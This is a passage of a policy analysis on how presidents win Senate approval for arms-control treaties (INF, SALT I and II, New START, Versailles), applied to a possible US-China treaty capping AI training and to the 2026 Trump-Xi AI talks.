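**The conservative revolt.** Some of Reagan's oldest supporters were appalled by his treaty with the Soviet Union. Howard Phillips, chairman of the Conservative Caucus, called him a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. Conservative groups ran newspaper advertisements comparing him with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who had appeased Hitler. Most of the other candidates for the 1988 Republican presidential nomination opposed the treaty, while Vice President George H. W. Bush defended it. Bob Dole, the Senate Republican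 leader and also a candidate, held back at first and then endorsed it. Even Nixon had joined Henry Kissinger in April 1987 in publicly warning against removing the missiles without further conditions.

The opponents mainly objected that removing the missiles would leave Western Europe more exposed to the larger Soviet army, and that the Soviets would cheat. The second objection was awkward for Reagan because his administration had formally accused Moscow of violating earlier agreements.

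Reagan answered the charge that the Soviets would cheat with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify," and with the most intrusive inspections the two countries had ever accepted. American inspectors would count missiles at Soviet bases, watch crews destroy them, and live outside a missile factory at Votkinsk to check what left it. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year for the first three years. MIRI's draft AI treaty would also allow up to twenty challenge inspections a year.

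The Soviets received matching inspection rights in the United States, including a permanent post at a plant in Utah. American negotiators had at first demanded the right to inspect almost any suspected site, but they retreated in 1987 when it looked as if the Soviets might agree, because intelligence agencies and military contractors did not want Soviet inspectors walking through American plants under the same rule. An AI treaty would raise the same problem for data centers.

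Inspections did little to ease the worry about Western Europe, but they gave undecided senators a reason to believe that the United States would catch violations. Senators cared enough about inspections that in May 1988 the Senate's leaders delayed taking up the treaty until American and Soviet officials had settled disputes about how they would work. Conservatives then proposed amendments that would have forced a new negotiation, and the Senate rejected them.

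**The vote.** On May 27, 1988, two days before Reagan arrived in Moscow for another summit, the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. The conservative revolt, loud as it was, had produced only four Republican votes against it. (The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.)

The vote count also allows a rough estimate of how much Reagan's reputation helped. With 98 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. Fifty-one Democrats supported it, so it needed 15 of the 46 Republicans and received 42. A Democratic president might also have won approval for the same treaty, but only narrowly. With the support of a third of the Republicans, the share President Obama won for New START, it would have had just enough votes. At the Republican rate of support for the 1999 test ban, it would have fallen 12 votes short. This comparison can't separate the effect of Reagan being a hawk from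 the effect of his being a Republican.

### What Gorbachev contributed

Goldfien concludes that hawks are best placed to make peace in democracies and doves in autocracies, because a leader's credibility with the public matters only if the public can remove the leader. Reagan had to persuade voters and senators. Gorbachev was a dove and acted like one, which the standard argument treats as a handicap, but he did not face elections and could replace hard-liners such as the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko without worrying about looking weak. The usual Nixon-to-China story does not cover this difference because it leaves out the other leader.

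Reagan's reputation also affected Gorbachev's choices. A Soviet leader would not want to make concessions for a treaty that the Senate then rejected. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Goldfien quotes, argues that Soviet officials knew a deal with Reagan "would stick." In July 1986 Nixon encouraged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer successor. Gorbachev later wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that the American people trusted him.

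Gorbachev also made the treaty easier to sell in the United States. Goldfien credits him with being pragmatic about old obstacles, including inspections and whether to count British and French nuclear weapons. When he came to Washington to sign the treaty, twice as many Americans had a favorable view of him as an unfavorable one, and 60 percent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. Approval of Reagan's Soviet policy rose as the two sides talked more, whereas approval of President Carter's had fallen as Carter sought cooperation. That contrast supports the idea that hawks have an advantage, but Carter was dealing with Leonid Brezhnev, whose army invaded Afghanistan. Gorbachev probably deserves credit for some of the public support that writers attribute to Reagan's toughness.

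Goldfien's other case is the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Menachem Begin, an elected hawk, reached an agreement with Anwar Sadat, a dove who ruled Egypt without competitive elections. Just before Israel's parliament voted on the deal, 75 percent of Israelis supported it. The two cases show the mechanism operating in very different conflicts. But both ended in success, so they can't show how often the same pairing fails, and Goldfien suggests that future research look at all international rivalries.

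### Trump's talks with Xi Jinping in 2026

Trump is the obvious candidate to play Nixon's role on AI. He has often described AI as a race with China, and told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But he has also discussed AI's dangers with Chinese President Xi Jinping at three meetings this year.

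During Trump's visit to China in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry announced this a few days later, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. These would be the first such talks under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

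In a fact sheet on Xi's September state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not only about AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

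The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" by AI and once as covering only "major military actions." Only the first wording would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target.

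The Chinese account of the same meeting is much vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to keep AI under human control, but the article doesn't mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

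| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI | The White House announced them in September | The foreign ministry announced them in May |
| Channel for AI incidents | The White House announced it in September | The government announced it too, according to CBS News |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Bessent described it in a television interview | The report of the meeting contains only Xi's general call for human control |

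The evidence for the incident channel is a little less solid than the evidence for the talks. Both governments said they had agreed to set it up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Foreign Minister Wang Yi mentioned only using "AI dialogue mechanisms" and preventing misuse when he briefed reporters on the visit, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The only source for the military understanding is one American official. It would also be less new than it sounds, because President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that a president does not need to be a hawk to make a pledge of this kind.

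Trump has meanwhile rejected anything stronger. On the morning of the September summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is," according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. Accounts of his next sentence differ. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, reported that he opposed "any form of robust regulation," which could include rules made in Washington. Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which might leave room for national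 rules or a deal between two governments. Both reported that he also opposed attempts to control or stifle AI.

The three meetings show that Trump is willing to negotiate with China about AI, and a hawkish president's advantage in winning approval matters only if he is willing to negotiate. They don't show whether Trump could win approval for a treaty, because nothing that came out of them needed a vote in Congress, limited what American companies may build or let a foreign inspector into a data center. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, was doubtful about going further. Kreps told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

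### Who counts as a hawk on AI

During the Cold War, senators who distrusted the Soviets usually also disliked limits on American weapons, and Reagan's reputation reassured them on both counts. On AI, distrust of China and dislike of regulation are separate attitudes. A politician can want to beat China and still regulate AI companies heavily at home, or can welcome Chinese trade and oppose almost all regulation.

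Senators learn something from a president's signature only if it goes against the president's known leanings. They would have at least two doubts about a cap on training runs. China might not obey it, and the danger might not be serious enough to justify holding back American companies. A president known for hostility to China could ease the first doubt, because senators would expect such a president to see through Chinese promises, but that reputation would do less to ease the second. A president known for opposing regulation could help there, since such a president would accept a cap only on strong evidence of danger.

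Trump has opposed AI guardrails for years, and his record is clear enough to give him the advantage hawkish presidents have. If he signed a treaty that capped AI training, he would surprise almost everyone, and Republican senators who share his views would have reason to ask what had changed. Reagan had a similar record of opposing détente before 1985.

Trump's record on China is more mixed. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under license, and CBS News described Trump as showing Xi "unusual warmth" in September. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December. Senators could infer from friendly meetings, as they could from repeated deals, that Trump likes agreements with Xi for their own sake. His signature would then be weaker evidence that China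 could be trusted.

The premise that presidents know more than the public is also weaker for AI. Cold War presidents knew far more about Soviet missiles than the public did. The government may know more than anyone else about Chinese AI programs, but American companies know the most about their own unreleased models, and many scientists outside government have informed opinions about the danger. A president's change of mind would therefore be better evidence about China's reliability than about the risk from AI. To persuade senators of the risk, a president would probably need support from technical experts, or an incident that senators could see for themselves.

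Under Goldfien's theory, Xi's attitude would matter as much as Trump's. Xi does not face competitive elections and has repeatedly called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. In July he also urged countries to adopt shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On this subject, Xi sounds more like a dove than Trump does. But Gorbachev accepted inspectors and gave up more missiles than the Americans did, whereas Xi has so far only made statements. China also trails the United States in AI and would gain from rules that slowed the leading country, so a hawkish senator could dismiss Xi's appeals as self-interested. They would be harder to dismiss if China opened a large data center to American inspectors.

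Even if Trump had Reagan's credibility with hawks, he would also need votes from doves, which the Nixon-to-China argument assumes he would get. That assumption was reasonable for arms control, which Democratic senators have supported under presidents of both parties. The Senate has never voted on an AI treaty, so nobody knows whether Democrats would support one as reliably. Even if every Republican voted in favor, Trump would need 23 Democrats in the new Senate, and they would have little reason to trust his word.

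## The concessions presidents make to win over doubtful senators

If a president's signature does not reassure enough senators, the president can offer them something besides the treaty. Political scientists call this a side payment, and in arms control it has usually meant funding for weapons the treaty does not limit. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps and colleagues argue that dovish presidents can get treaties approved too, but must make larger concessions than hawks do. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could also have gone to China, "but his ticket would have been more expensive." The premium in the title refers to the additional concessions a dove must make.

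### Why a bought endorsement can still persuade

The model behind this argument has three American players: the president, the pivotal senator and an endorser. The endorser is a senator with expert knowledge of defense whose advice less informed colleagues follow. A treaty is safe if the rival will keep to it and unsafe if the rival will cheat. The president and the endorser know which it is, but the pivotal senator knows only the odds. The president proposes a treaty, with or without a side payment. The endorser then decides whether to support it, and the pivotal senator votes after seeing any side payment and the endorser's decision.

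All three value the outcome by the formula introduced earlier, (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*), where *m* is American military spending, *f* is the rival's and *g* is hawkishness. Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut each to 0.1. If the rival complies, the American share of the prize stays at one-half, and everyone gains the 0.1 that the cut frees for civilian use. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.2, the American share falls to one-third and the gain is 0.1 − *g*/6, which is smaller for hawks.

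| Player | *g* | Gain from a safe treaty | Gain from an unsafe treaty | Partisan gain if the treaty fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.017 | None |
| Hawkish president | 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.033 | None |
| Pivotal senator | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.05 | None, or 0.05 |
| Endorser | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.12 |

A dovish president is better off with the treaty even if the rival cheats. Facing a rival that spends 0.2, the dove would ideally spend about 0.12, so the treaty mostly makes a cut the dove already wanted. A hawkish president, whose ideal is the current 0.2, would sign only a safe treaty. Only the hawk's signature is therefore evidence that the treaty is safe, as in the Nixon-to-China argument.

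A pivotal senator who knows only that a dovish president signed the treaty has to judge it by the chance that the rival will comply. With no partisan motive, the senator approves the treaty if that chance is above one-third. If defeating the president is worth 0.05 to the senator, the chance has to be above two-thirds. A senator who thinks the rival is as likely to comply as not would therefore reject, for partisan reasons, a treaty they would otherwise approve.

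The endorser could show the pivotal senator whether the treaty is safe, but this endorser is a strong partisan who values even a safe treaty at only 0.10 and would gain 0.12 from its defeat. Without a payment, the endorser therefore stays silent whether the treaty is safe or not. The president can then either accept smaller American cuts, which the endorser would support without a payment, or submit the treaty unendorsed and risk rejection by the pivotal senator. The pivotal senator has to reject some treaties from doves, because doves would submit unsafe ones too if approval were certain.

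The smallest payment the endorser will accept depends on what the endorser knows. Support for a safe treaty requires at least 0.02, the difference between 0.12 and 0.10. Support for an unsafe treaty requires 0.17, because the endorser gives up the 0.12 and also loses 0.05 from the treaty itself. If the endorser comes out in favor after receiving 0.03, the pivotal senator can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe, even though everyone knows that the president paid for the endorsement. A payment of 0.17 or more would convince nobody, because it would also buy support for an unsafe treaty. A dove with an unsafe treaty would have no reason to offer that much, since the treaty is worth only 0.017 to a dove.

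The two concessions differ in size by *g*/6, or 0.15 here. Partisanship raises both by the same amount, while hawkishness widens the gap. An endorser who cared nothing about the country's position abroad would demand the same concession for any treaty, so the endorsement would provide no evidence about the treaty. Dovish presidents therefore need hawks to vouch for them, and hawks can demand concessions in return.

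Kreps and colleagues expect presidents to bargain with the endorser rather than the pivotal senator. The endorser can recognize a safe treaty, so a president who has one does not need to outbid what a president with an unsafe treaty might offer. The bargain also changes the treaty. If the president can choose how deep its cuts are, the best package has the cuts that someone whose hawkishness is halfway between the president's and the endorser's would choose.

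The argument rests on some strong assumptions. The pivotal senator must see the whole payment and have a fair idea of what the endorser would charge in each case. The payment and the treaty must take effect together or not at all, and the rival must not back out because of the payment. (In their proofs, Kreps and colleagues also assume that every player is more hawkish than the dove in this example, but the example's sums do not depend on that.)

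### SALT I and the weapons Nixon already wanted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, produced an interim agreement in 1972 that left the Soviet Union with more missiles than the United States. The Soviets could keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the Americans 1,054 (Oyos 1996, *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*). American missiles were more advanced, and some carried several warheads, but hawks could attack the unequal limits.

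Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for new weapons in return for their support. Miller calls this a "fairly explicit condition." Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, which required little political sacrifice. Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway, and Nixon had requested more money for Trident before the talks ended.

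Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat, was the most important hawk in the Senate. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment calling for equal limits in any later treaty, and Jackson in effect accepted a promise to fix the imbalance next time. The White House also purged the government's arms control agency, partly to please hawks, which suited Nixon too. He worried little about the Republican right, which, as his aide Alexander Haig put it, had "nowhere else to go."

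SALT I fits the model, since Nixon, a hawkish president, won approval easily with concessions he hardly minded making. But it is a weak test, because Nixon already wanted so much of what the hawks wanted that nobody can tell what they would have demanded from a president who disliked new weapons.

The promised weapons were also slow to arrive. In a 1979 film opposing SALT II, excerpted in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT (1979)*, the officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1972 says he backed SALT I because of Nixon's firm commitment to modernize American forces. Another speaker complains that Washington has since canceled, delayed or stretched out every program it promised. The film is one-sided, and its complaint lumps together different cases. President Carter had canceled the B-1, but the Navy had launched the first Trident submarine by the end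 of 1979. Still, hawks who believed the complaint had a reason to ask for larger concessions and faster delivery the next time a president wanted their votes.

### Carter, Nunn and SALT II

Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on June 18, 1979. It set equal ceilings for both countries, as Jackson had demanded. Critics objected that it left out a Soviet bomber capable of reaching the United States and did too little about the Soviets' largest missiles.

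Few senators doubted that Carter was a dove. In his inaugural address, he had named eliminating nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. In 1977, 40 senators had voted against his choice of chief negotiator, Paul Warnke, whom critics thought too soft. That was six more than opponents needed to defeat a treaty (Platt 1982, *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*). In November 1978, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that Carter had to keep every vote he had and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

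The Joint Chiefs agreed to support SALT II fairly easily after the White House promised more defense spending. Finding a senator to endorse it was harder. Carter's team courted Senator Henry Jackson by keeping his ally, General Edward Rowny, on the negotiating delegation. But Rowny resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

The White House then turned to Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who was preparing to run for president. Carter's aides expected Baker to demand a "huge and well-publicized price," and in late June he announced his opposition. In the model's terms, Baker's partisan gain from defeating Carter may have been too large for any concession Carter could accept to offset. Platt also blames the White House. Carter had campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978, and his administration turned down Baker's offer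 to act as a go-between with moderate senators.

That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whose colleagues respected his knowledge of the military. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that the subject "hurts your head," so senators look for "somebody you can trust." Nunn had some doubts about the treaty, but he cared most about the defense budget. In July 1979 he offered his support in return for a substantial increase. In August he and two colleagues asked for growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, when Carter had proposed 3. Kissinger likewise told the Foreign Relations Committee that he could not endorse the treaty without a firm commitment to military spending, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Kissinger*.

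Carter resisted in public through the summer, conceded part of the increase in October and announced a larger program on December 12. In *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council* (1979), he argued for SALT II and promised that defense funding would grow by more than 5 percent in 1981 and by an average of more than 4½ percent a year over five years. Funding authority lets the Pentagon sign contracts, but much of the money goes out in later years. Actual spending in 1981 would therefore grow more slowly, by something over 3 percent, about the rate Carter had already promised the NATO allies.

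Five days later, Nunn and 18 other senators, eight Democrats and eleven Republicans in all, wrote to Carter about the country's slipping military position. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979), Carter thanked them for commending his defense program and predicted "prompt ratification." The senators had welcomed his concession on defense but had not yet given him their support.

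Doves also wanted concessions. Senator George McGovern of South Dakota said he would vote for SALT II only if the Senate also adopted a declaration calling for deep cuts in the next treaty. *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which also wanted deeper cuts, reports that the Foreign Relations Committee accepted his declaration unanimously. The declaration was not binding and required almost nothing of Carter, but it shows that a president may have to make concessions to hawks and doves at the same time.

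**How close Carter came.** Kreps and colleagues think that he had nearly succeeded when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believed that the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid-to-late August. Other people who followed the fight disagreed:

| Source | View of the treaty's chances before the invasion |
|---|---|
| FAS, late November 1979 | Likely to pass with a few changes that the Soviets could accept |
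| Oyos, looking back | Too close to call |
| Rowny, who opposed the treaty | About 55 votes, and stalled for months |

Rowny's count comes from an oral history, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*. The committee votes were not encouraging either. The Foreign Relations Committee backed the treaty 9 to 6, short of the two-thirds it would need in the full Senate. The Armed Services Committee adopted a report against the treaty by 10 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*. Nunn opposed releasing that report, and observers thought he was leaning toward approval. On balance, approval was possible in December, but not likely enough to call the deal nearly done.

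The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan fits the model well. It persuaded many senators that the Soviets were dangerous, and in the worked example the concession needed to win an endorser rises from 0.02 to 0.17 when a safe treaty becomes unsafe. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to delay the vote, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. But public support had been falling well before the invasion, from 72 percent in April to 43 percent in September in the NBC News and Associated Press polls that Platt cites.

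Platt blames the failure on political mismanagement, and one of his examples shows a weakness in the model. In November 1977, John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, asked for a simple chart showing how well the United States could verify the limits on each kind of weapon. He received it about eight months later from a mid-level official, without the backing of the president or the intelligence chief, and he eventually opposed the treaty. The model assumes that an expert senator already knows whether a treaty is safe, but Glenn knew only what the executive branch told him. A larger defense budget would not have answered his question.

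The outcome also didn't fit the model's rule that the concession and the treaty either both go through or both fail. Carter kept raising military spending after he shelved the treaty, so hawks got much of what they had asked for without having to vote on the treaty. Soviet behavior would probably have pushed spending up anyway. Both governments said they would respect the treaty's limits, and the United States did so until November 1986, when President Reagan exceeded them. Fifty-seven senators, 47 of them Democrats, then urged him to return to the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II*. Even then, the treaty's known supporters were ten votes short of the two-thirds needed to approve it.

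### New START and the $85 billion

The two most recent treaties on long-range nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison, because their terms were similar. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each, and President Obama's New START set the limit at 1,550. The difference was smaller than it looks, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Bush's negotiators finished the Moscow Treaty in five months and relied on an older treaty's inspections instead of adding new ones. The Senate approved it unanimously, even though Senator John Kerry called it as "flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered.

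Obama needed nine Republican votes if every senator took part, and many Republicans did not trust him to bargain hard. Jeff Sessions of Alabama argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia policy in Obama's White House, told Kreps that Bush could have told legislators "trust us" but Obama could not. By then Russia had also invaded Georgia, in 2008, and the older inspections had lapsed, so senators had a new set to examine.

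Republicans let Jon Kyl of Arizona, their second-ranking senator, negotiate for them. Kyl had long opposed arms control treaties. Administration officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama offered $80 billion to modernize the country's nuclear weapons when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans gained seats in November, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit missile defense.

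Kyl still turned against the treaty that November. Obama kept his offer of the money and won the endorsement of Bob Corker, a conservative Republican from Tennessee. His administration also gained support outside the Senate, including from secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents and from General James Cartwright, the second-ranking officer on the Joint Chiefs. The Senate approved the treaty in December.

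New START is good evidence that dovish presidents make larger concessions, since Bush had made almost none for a similar treaty. It is weaker evidence that the concessions worked by securing an informative endorsement. The senator Obama bargained with longest accepted the concessions but voted no. Several of the endorsers who may have reassured Republicans had left office, and Kreps and colleagues describe no concessions to them. The money may also have won some votes directly, a possibility excluded from the model, in which concessions benefit only the endorser. Both senators from Tennessee, where the Oak Ridge complex makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons, voted for the treaty.

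The size of the premium is uncertain as well. Obama agreed that the arsenal needed work, so he would have spent some of the $85 billion without a treaty. He said the program went beyond what he preferred, but Kreps and colleagues do not say by how much. The clearest part of the premium is the $4.1 billion he added after the election, about 5 percent of the total.

### Do the payments cancel the arms control?

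McGovern and two other senators warned Carter in March 1979 that adding weapons outside the treaty would violate its spirit. By October McGovern was arguing that the bargaining itself drove the arms race. The country was "ending up with both a SALT treaty and arms escalation," he said, because each round of approval led to new weapons. Miller's figures partly support him. Between 1971 and 1980, the years of SALT, the United States doubled its deployed nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union tripled its own.

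The worked example gives a rough idea of how large the offset might be. Suppose the endorser takes the 0.02 in the form of extra military spending that the treaty does not cover. That requires about 0.019 more spending, which leaves the United States at 0.119 instead of 0.1, offsetting roughly a fifth of its cut. A more partisan endorser would demand more. But even reversing the entire American cut, while the rival kept to its own, would be worth only 0.05 to this endorser. If the partisan gain from defeating the treaty rose above 0.15, no amount of extra military spending would be enough.

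Kreps and colleagues accept that the offset is real, and even allow that a strong dove who signs a treaty with deep cuts could end up with a larger total military effort than a milder dove. Voters might not notice, because they hear more about the treaty than about the weapons that went with it.

The objection is weaker where a president would have bought the weapons anyway, as Nixon would have. An official in Carter's administration made the same claim about its program in a 1979 statement quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, saying that the increases planned with SALT "would still be needed without it." The administration had an obvious interest in saying so, since it did not want to look as if it were trading military spending for votes. The claim could not be entirely right if Nunn had used the treaty to extract higher spending from Carter, as Carter later said.

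Treaties also have benefits that total military spending doesn't measure. Oyos argues that SALT II's ceilings and verification rules made the other side's forces easier to predict, which is valuable even when both sides are still building. But the weapons and factories funded to win senators' support can outlast that benefit. They last for decades, and New START has expired. The modernization money also went to an arsenal larger than the Pentagon thought necessary. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the Pentagon found in 2013 that the United States could meet its needs with up to a third fewer deployed weapons than New START allowed.

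### Possible payments for an AI treaty: an analysis

No president has offered senators concessions in return for an AI treaty, so any list of possible ones relies on analogy with arms control. The nuclear cases suggest that an endorser must be able to defend the concession on security grounds. Kreps and colleagues think that a favor unrelated to defense would look unseemly and weaken the endorser's claim that the treaty is safe. The concession must also leave the treaty's limits intact. This was simple with nuclear weapons, because a new submarine does not break a ban on nuclear tests, but it is harder with AI, because the same chips, electricity and engineers can be used for permitted or forbidden projects.

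**Chip export controls.** Tighter controls would appeal to senators who expect China to cheat, because China could do less damage by cheating if it had fewer advanced chips. They would also help the treaty by keeping computing power scarce. But China has to sign the treaty too. The Soviets and Russians do not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, but Beijing might ask for easier access to chips in return for accepting a cap on training, and a president could not then satisfy both China and the hawks.

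Looser export controls on chips might win over senators who want American chipmakers to sell more, but they would give China more chips to use if it cheated and inspectors more chips to find. This concession would defeat the treaty's purpose unless every exported chip went to a site that inspectors could monitor.

**Military AI** is the closest equivalent to nuclear modernization, and the most dangerous concession to get wrong. Exempting military training runs would defeat a treaty against superintelligence, because a general-purpose model is no safer when a defense department trains it, and China would claim the same exemption. A president could fund narrow systems, such as software that steers a drone or recognizes a mine, within a cap on training compute. Under the MIRI draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. But inspectors would still have to confirm what ran on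 military computers, and the armed forces would have good reasons to keep them out. Funding ships, missiles and other ordinary weapons would avoid most of that problem, but they would offset the treaty only in the loose sense that they contribute to the wider rivalry with China.

**Energy projects.** New power plants and transmission lines would please senators whose states got them, and general improvements to the grid would not harm the treaty. But these projects have little to do with whether China complies, so a senator's endorsement in return for a power plant would be weak evidence that the treaty is safe. Colleagues could learn nothing from the endorsement without knowing how much the plant was worth to that senator, which would be hard to judge. Power plants built specifically for large AI data centers would be worse, because they would let the US expand AI training quickly if the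 treaty collapsed and would give China a reason to prepare for a collapse too.

Money for satellites, chip tracking and inspectors has the fewest drawbacks. It would make cheating easier to detect, which would improve the treaty and address senators' doubts. A president who wanted the treaty would want this money too, and so would give up little by agreeing to it, just as Nixon gave up little by supporting Trident. For the same reason, hard bargainers might not count it as a concession. They might ask instead for insurance, such as a funded plan to resume training if China broke the agreement. Such a plan would reassure hawks, but if both countries had one, they would have less time to prevent a race should the treaty collapse.

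All of these concessions are aimed at senators who worry about China. They would do little for a senator who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous at all, and they could lose the votes of the treaty's natural supporters, as Carter risked losing McGovern's. In the Senate that convenes in January 2027, a concession that won over one Republican and drove away one Democrat would leave the treaty with no more votes than before. If Trump were seeking approval, he would have to win over Democrats, who might ask for stricter domestic rules on AI companies. Those rules would be compatible with a treaty but would go against his record.

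An AI treaty would probably also draw more interest groups into the bargaining than arms control treaties do, because a cap on training would directly affect some of the country's largest companies. Kreps and colleagues note that few interest groups take part in fights over arms control, whereas many do in areas such as trade, and each may need its own concession.

A final difficulty is that each side would want the other to act first. Senators who remember the complaints about SALT I would want the money before they voted, while a president who remembers Kyl would want the votes before paying. A congressional-executive agreement could partly solve this, because a single law could both approve the treaty and fund the concessions, so neither side would have to trust the other on the day of the vote. But Obama's promise covered ten years and an AI treaty might last for decades, and a later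 Congress could still cut the money while leaving the treaty in place.

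## Involving senators before a treaty is signed

President Carter had already signed SALT II when Senator Nunn said what he wanted in return for supporting it. Nunn could bargain over the defense budget, but changing the treaty itself would have required Soviet agreement. Presidents can also involve senators earlier, while negotiators can still change the draft.

Senators can be involved early in three ways. In briefings, officials tell senators how the talks are going and may ask for their views. Senators who serve as observers attend the talks and meet the negotiators but do not bargain. Senators on the delegation negotiate and usually sign the treaty. Senators who signed the treaty would find it harder to denounce than those who had only heard briefings, because they helped write it.

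Supporters of involving senators early expect it to win votes in three ways. Senators who follow the talks can judge the treaty and vouch for it to colleagues, like the endorser in Kreps and colleagues' model. They can also have their objections settled before the signing, when the text is easier to change. And a senator who shares the credit has less reason to deny the president a victory. In the earlier example, a share of the credit worth more than 0.05 would have changed the partisan senator's vote from no to yes.

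### The Treaty of Versailles

President Wilson, a Democrat, sailed to the Paris peace conference in December 1918, a month after the Republicans won the Senate by 49 seats to 47. He took no senators, leaving behind Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to become both majority leader and chairman of the Committee on Foreign Relations. The only Republican among the five American delegates was Henry White, a retired diplomat with little influence in his party.

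In February 1919, Wilson came home with a draft plan for the League of Nations and discussed it over dinner with members of the House and Senate foreign affairs committees. Days later, Lodge read out a declaration by 37 Republican senators and senators-elect that they could not accept the League in that form. In a Senate of 96, 33 votes were enough to defeat a treaty. Wilson returned to Paris and obtained several changes that critics had asked for, including a right to withdraw. Republicans had therefore received some information and had some influence on the treaty, but they got no share of the credit.

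Lodge's committee proposed fourteen reservations. The most important concerned Article X, in which League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence. Under the reservation, the United States would owe no such help unless Congress approved it in each case. Wilson thought this gutted the treaty and urged Democrats to vote against it.

| Vote | Version of the treaty | For–against |
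|---|---|---|
| November 19, 1919 | With the Lodge reservations | 39–55 |
| November 19, 1919 | Without reservations | 38–53 |
| March 19, 1920 | With similar reservations | 49–35 |

The last vote fell seven short of two-thirds. Twenty-eight Republicans and 21 Democrats voted for the treaty, and 12 Republicans and 23 Democrats voted against it. Of those who voted, 70 percent of Republicans supported it but only 48 percent of Democrats did. If seven of the Democrats who followed Wilson had switched, the treaty would have passed.

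These figures show that most Republican senators accepted the treaty once they had added their own conditions. Wilson then rejected those conditions, so the usual explanation for his defeat, that he left the Republicans at home, is incomplete. A Republican senator in Paris might have had the limit on Article X written into the text, where Wilson could have accepted it without appearing to surrender to Lodge. But if that senator had been Lodge, who despised Wilson, he might equally have walked out and attacked the talks with the authority of having been there.

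### The Washington naval treaties

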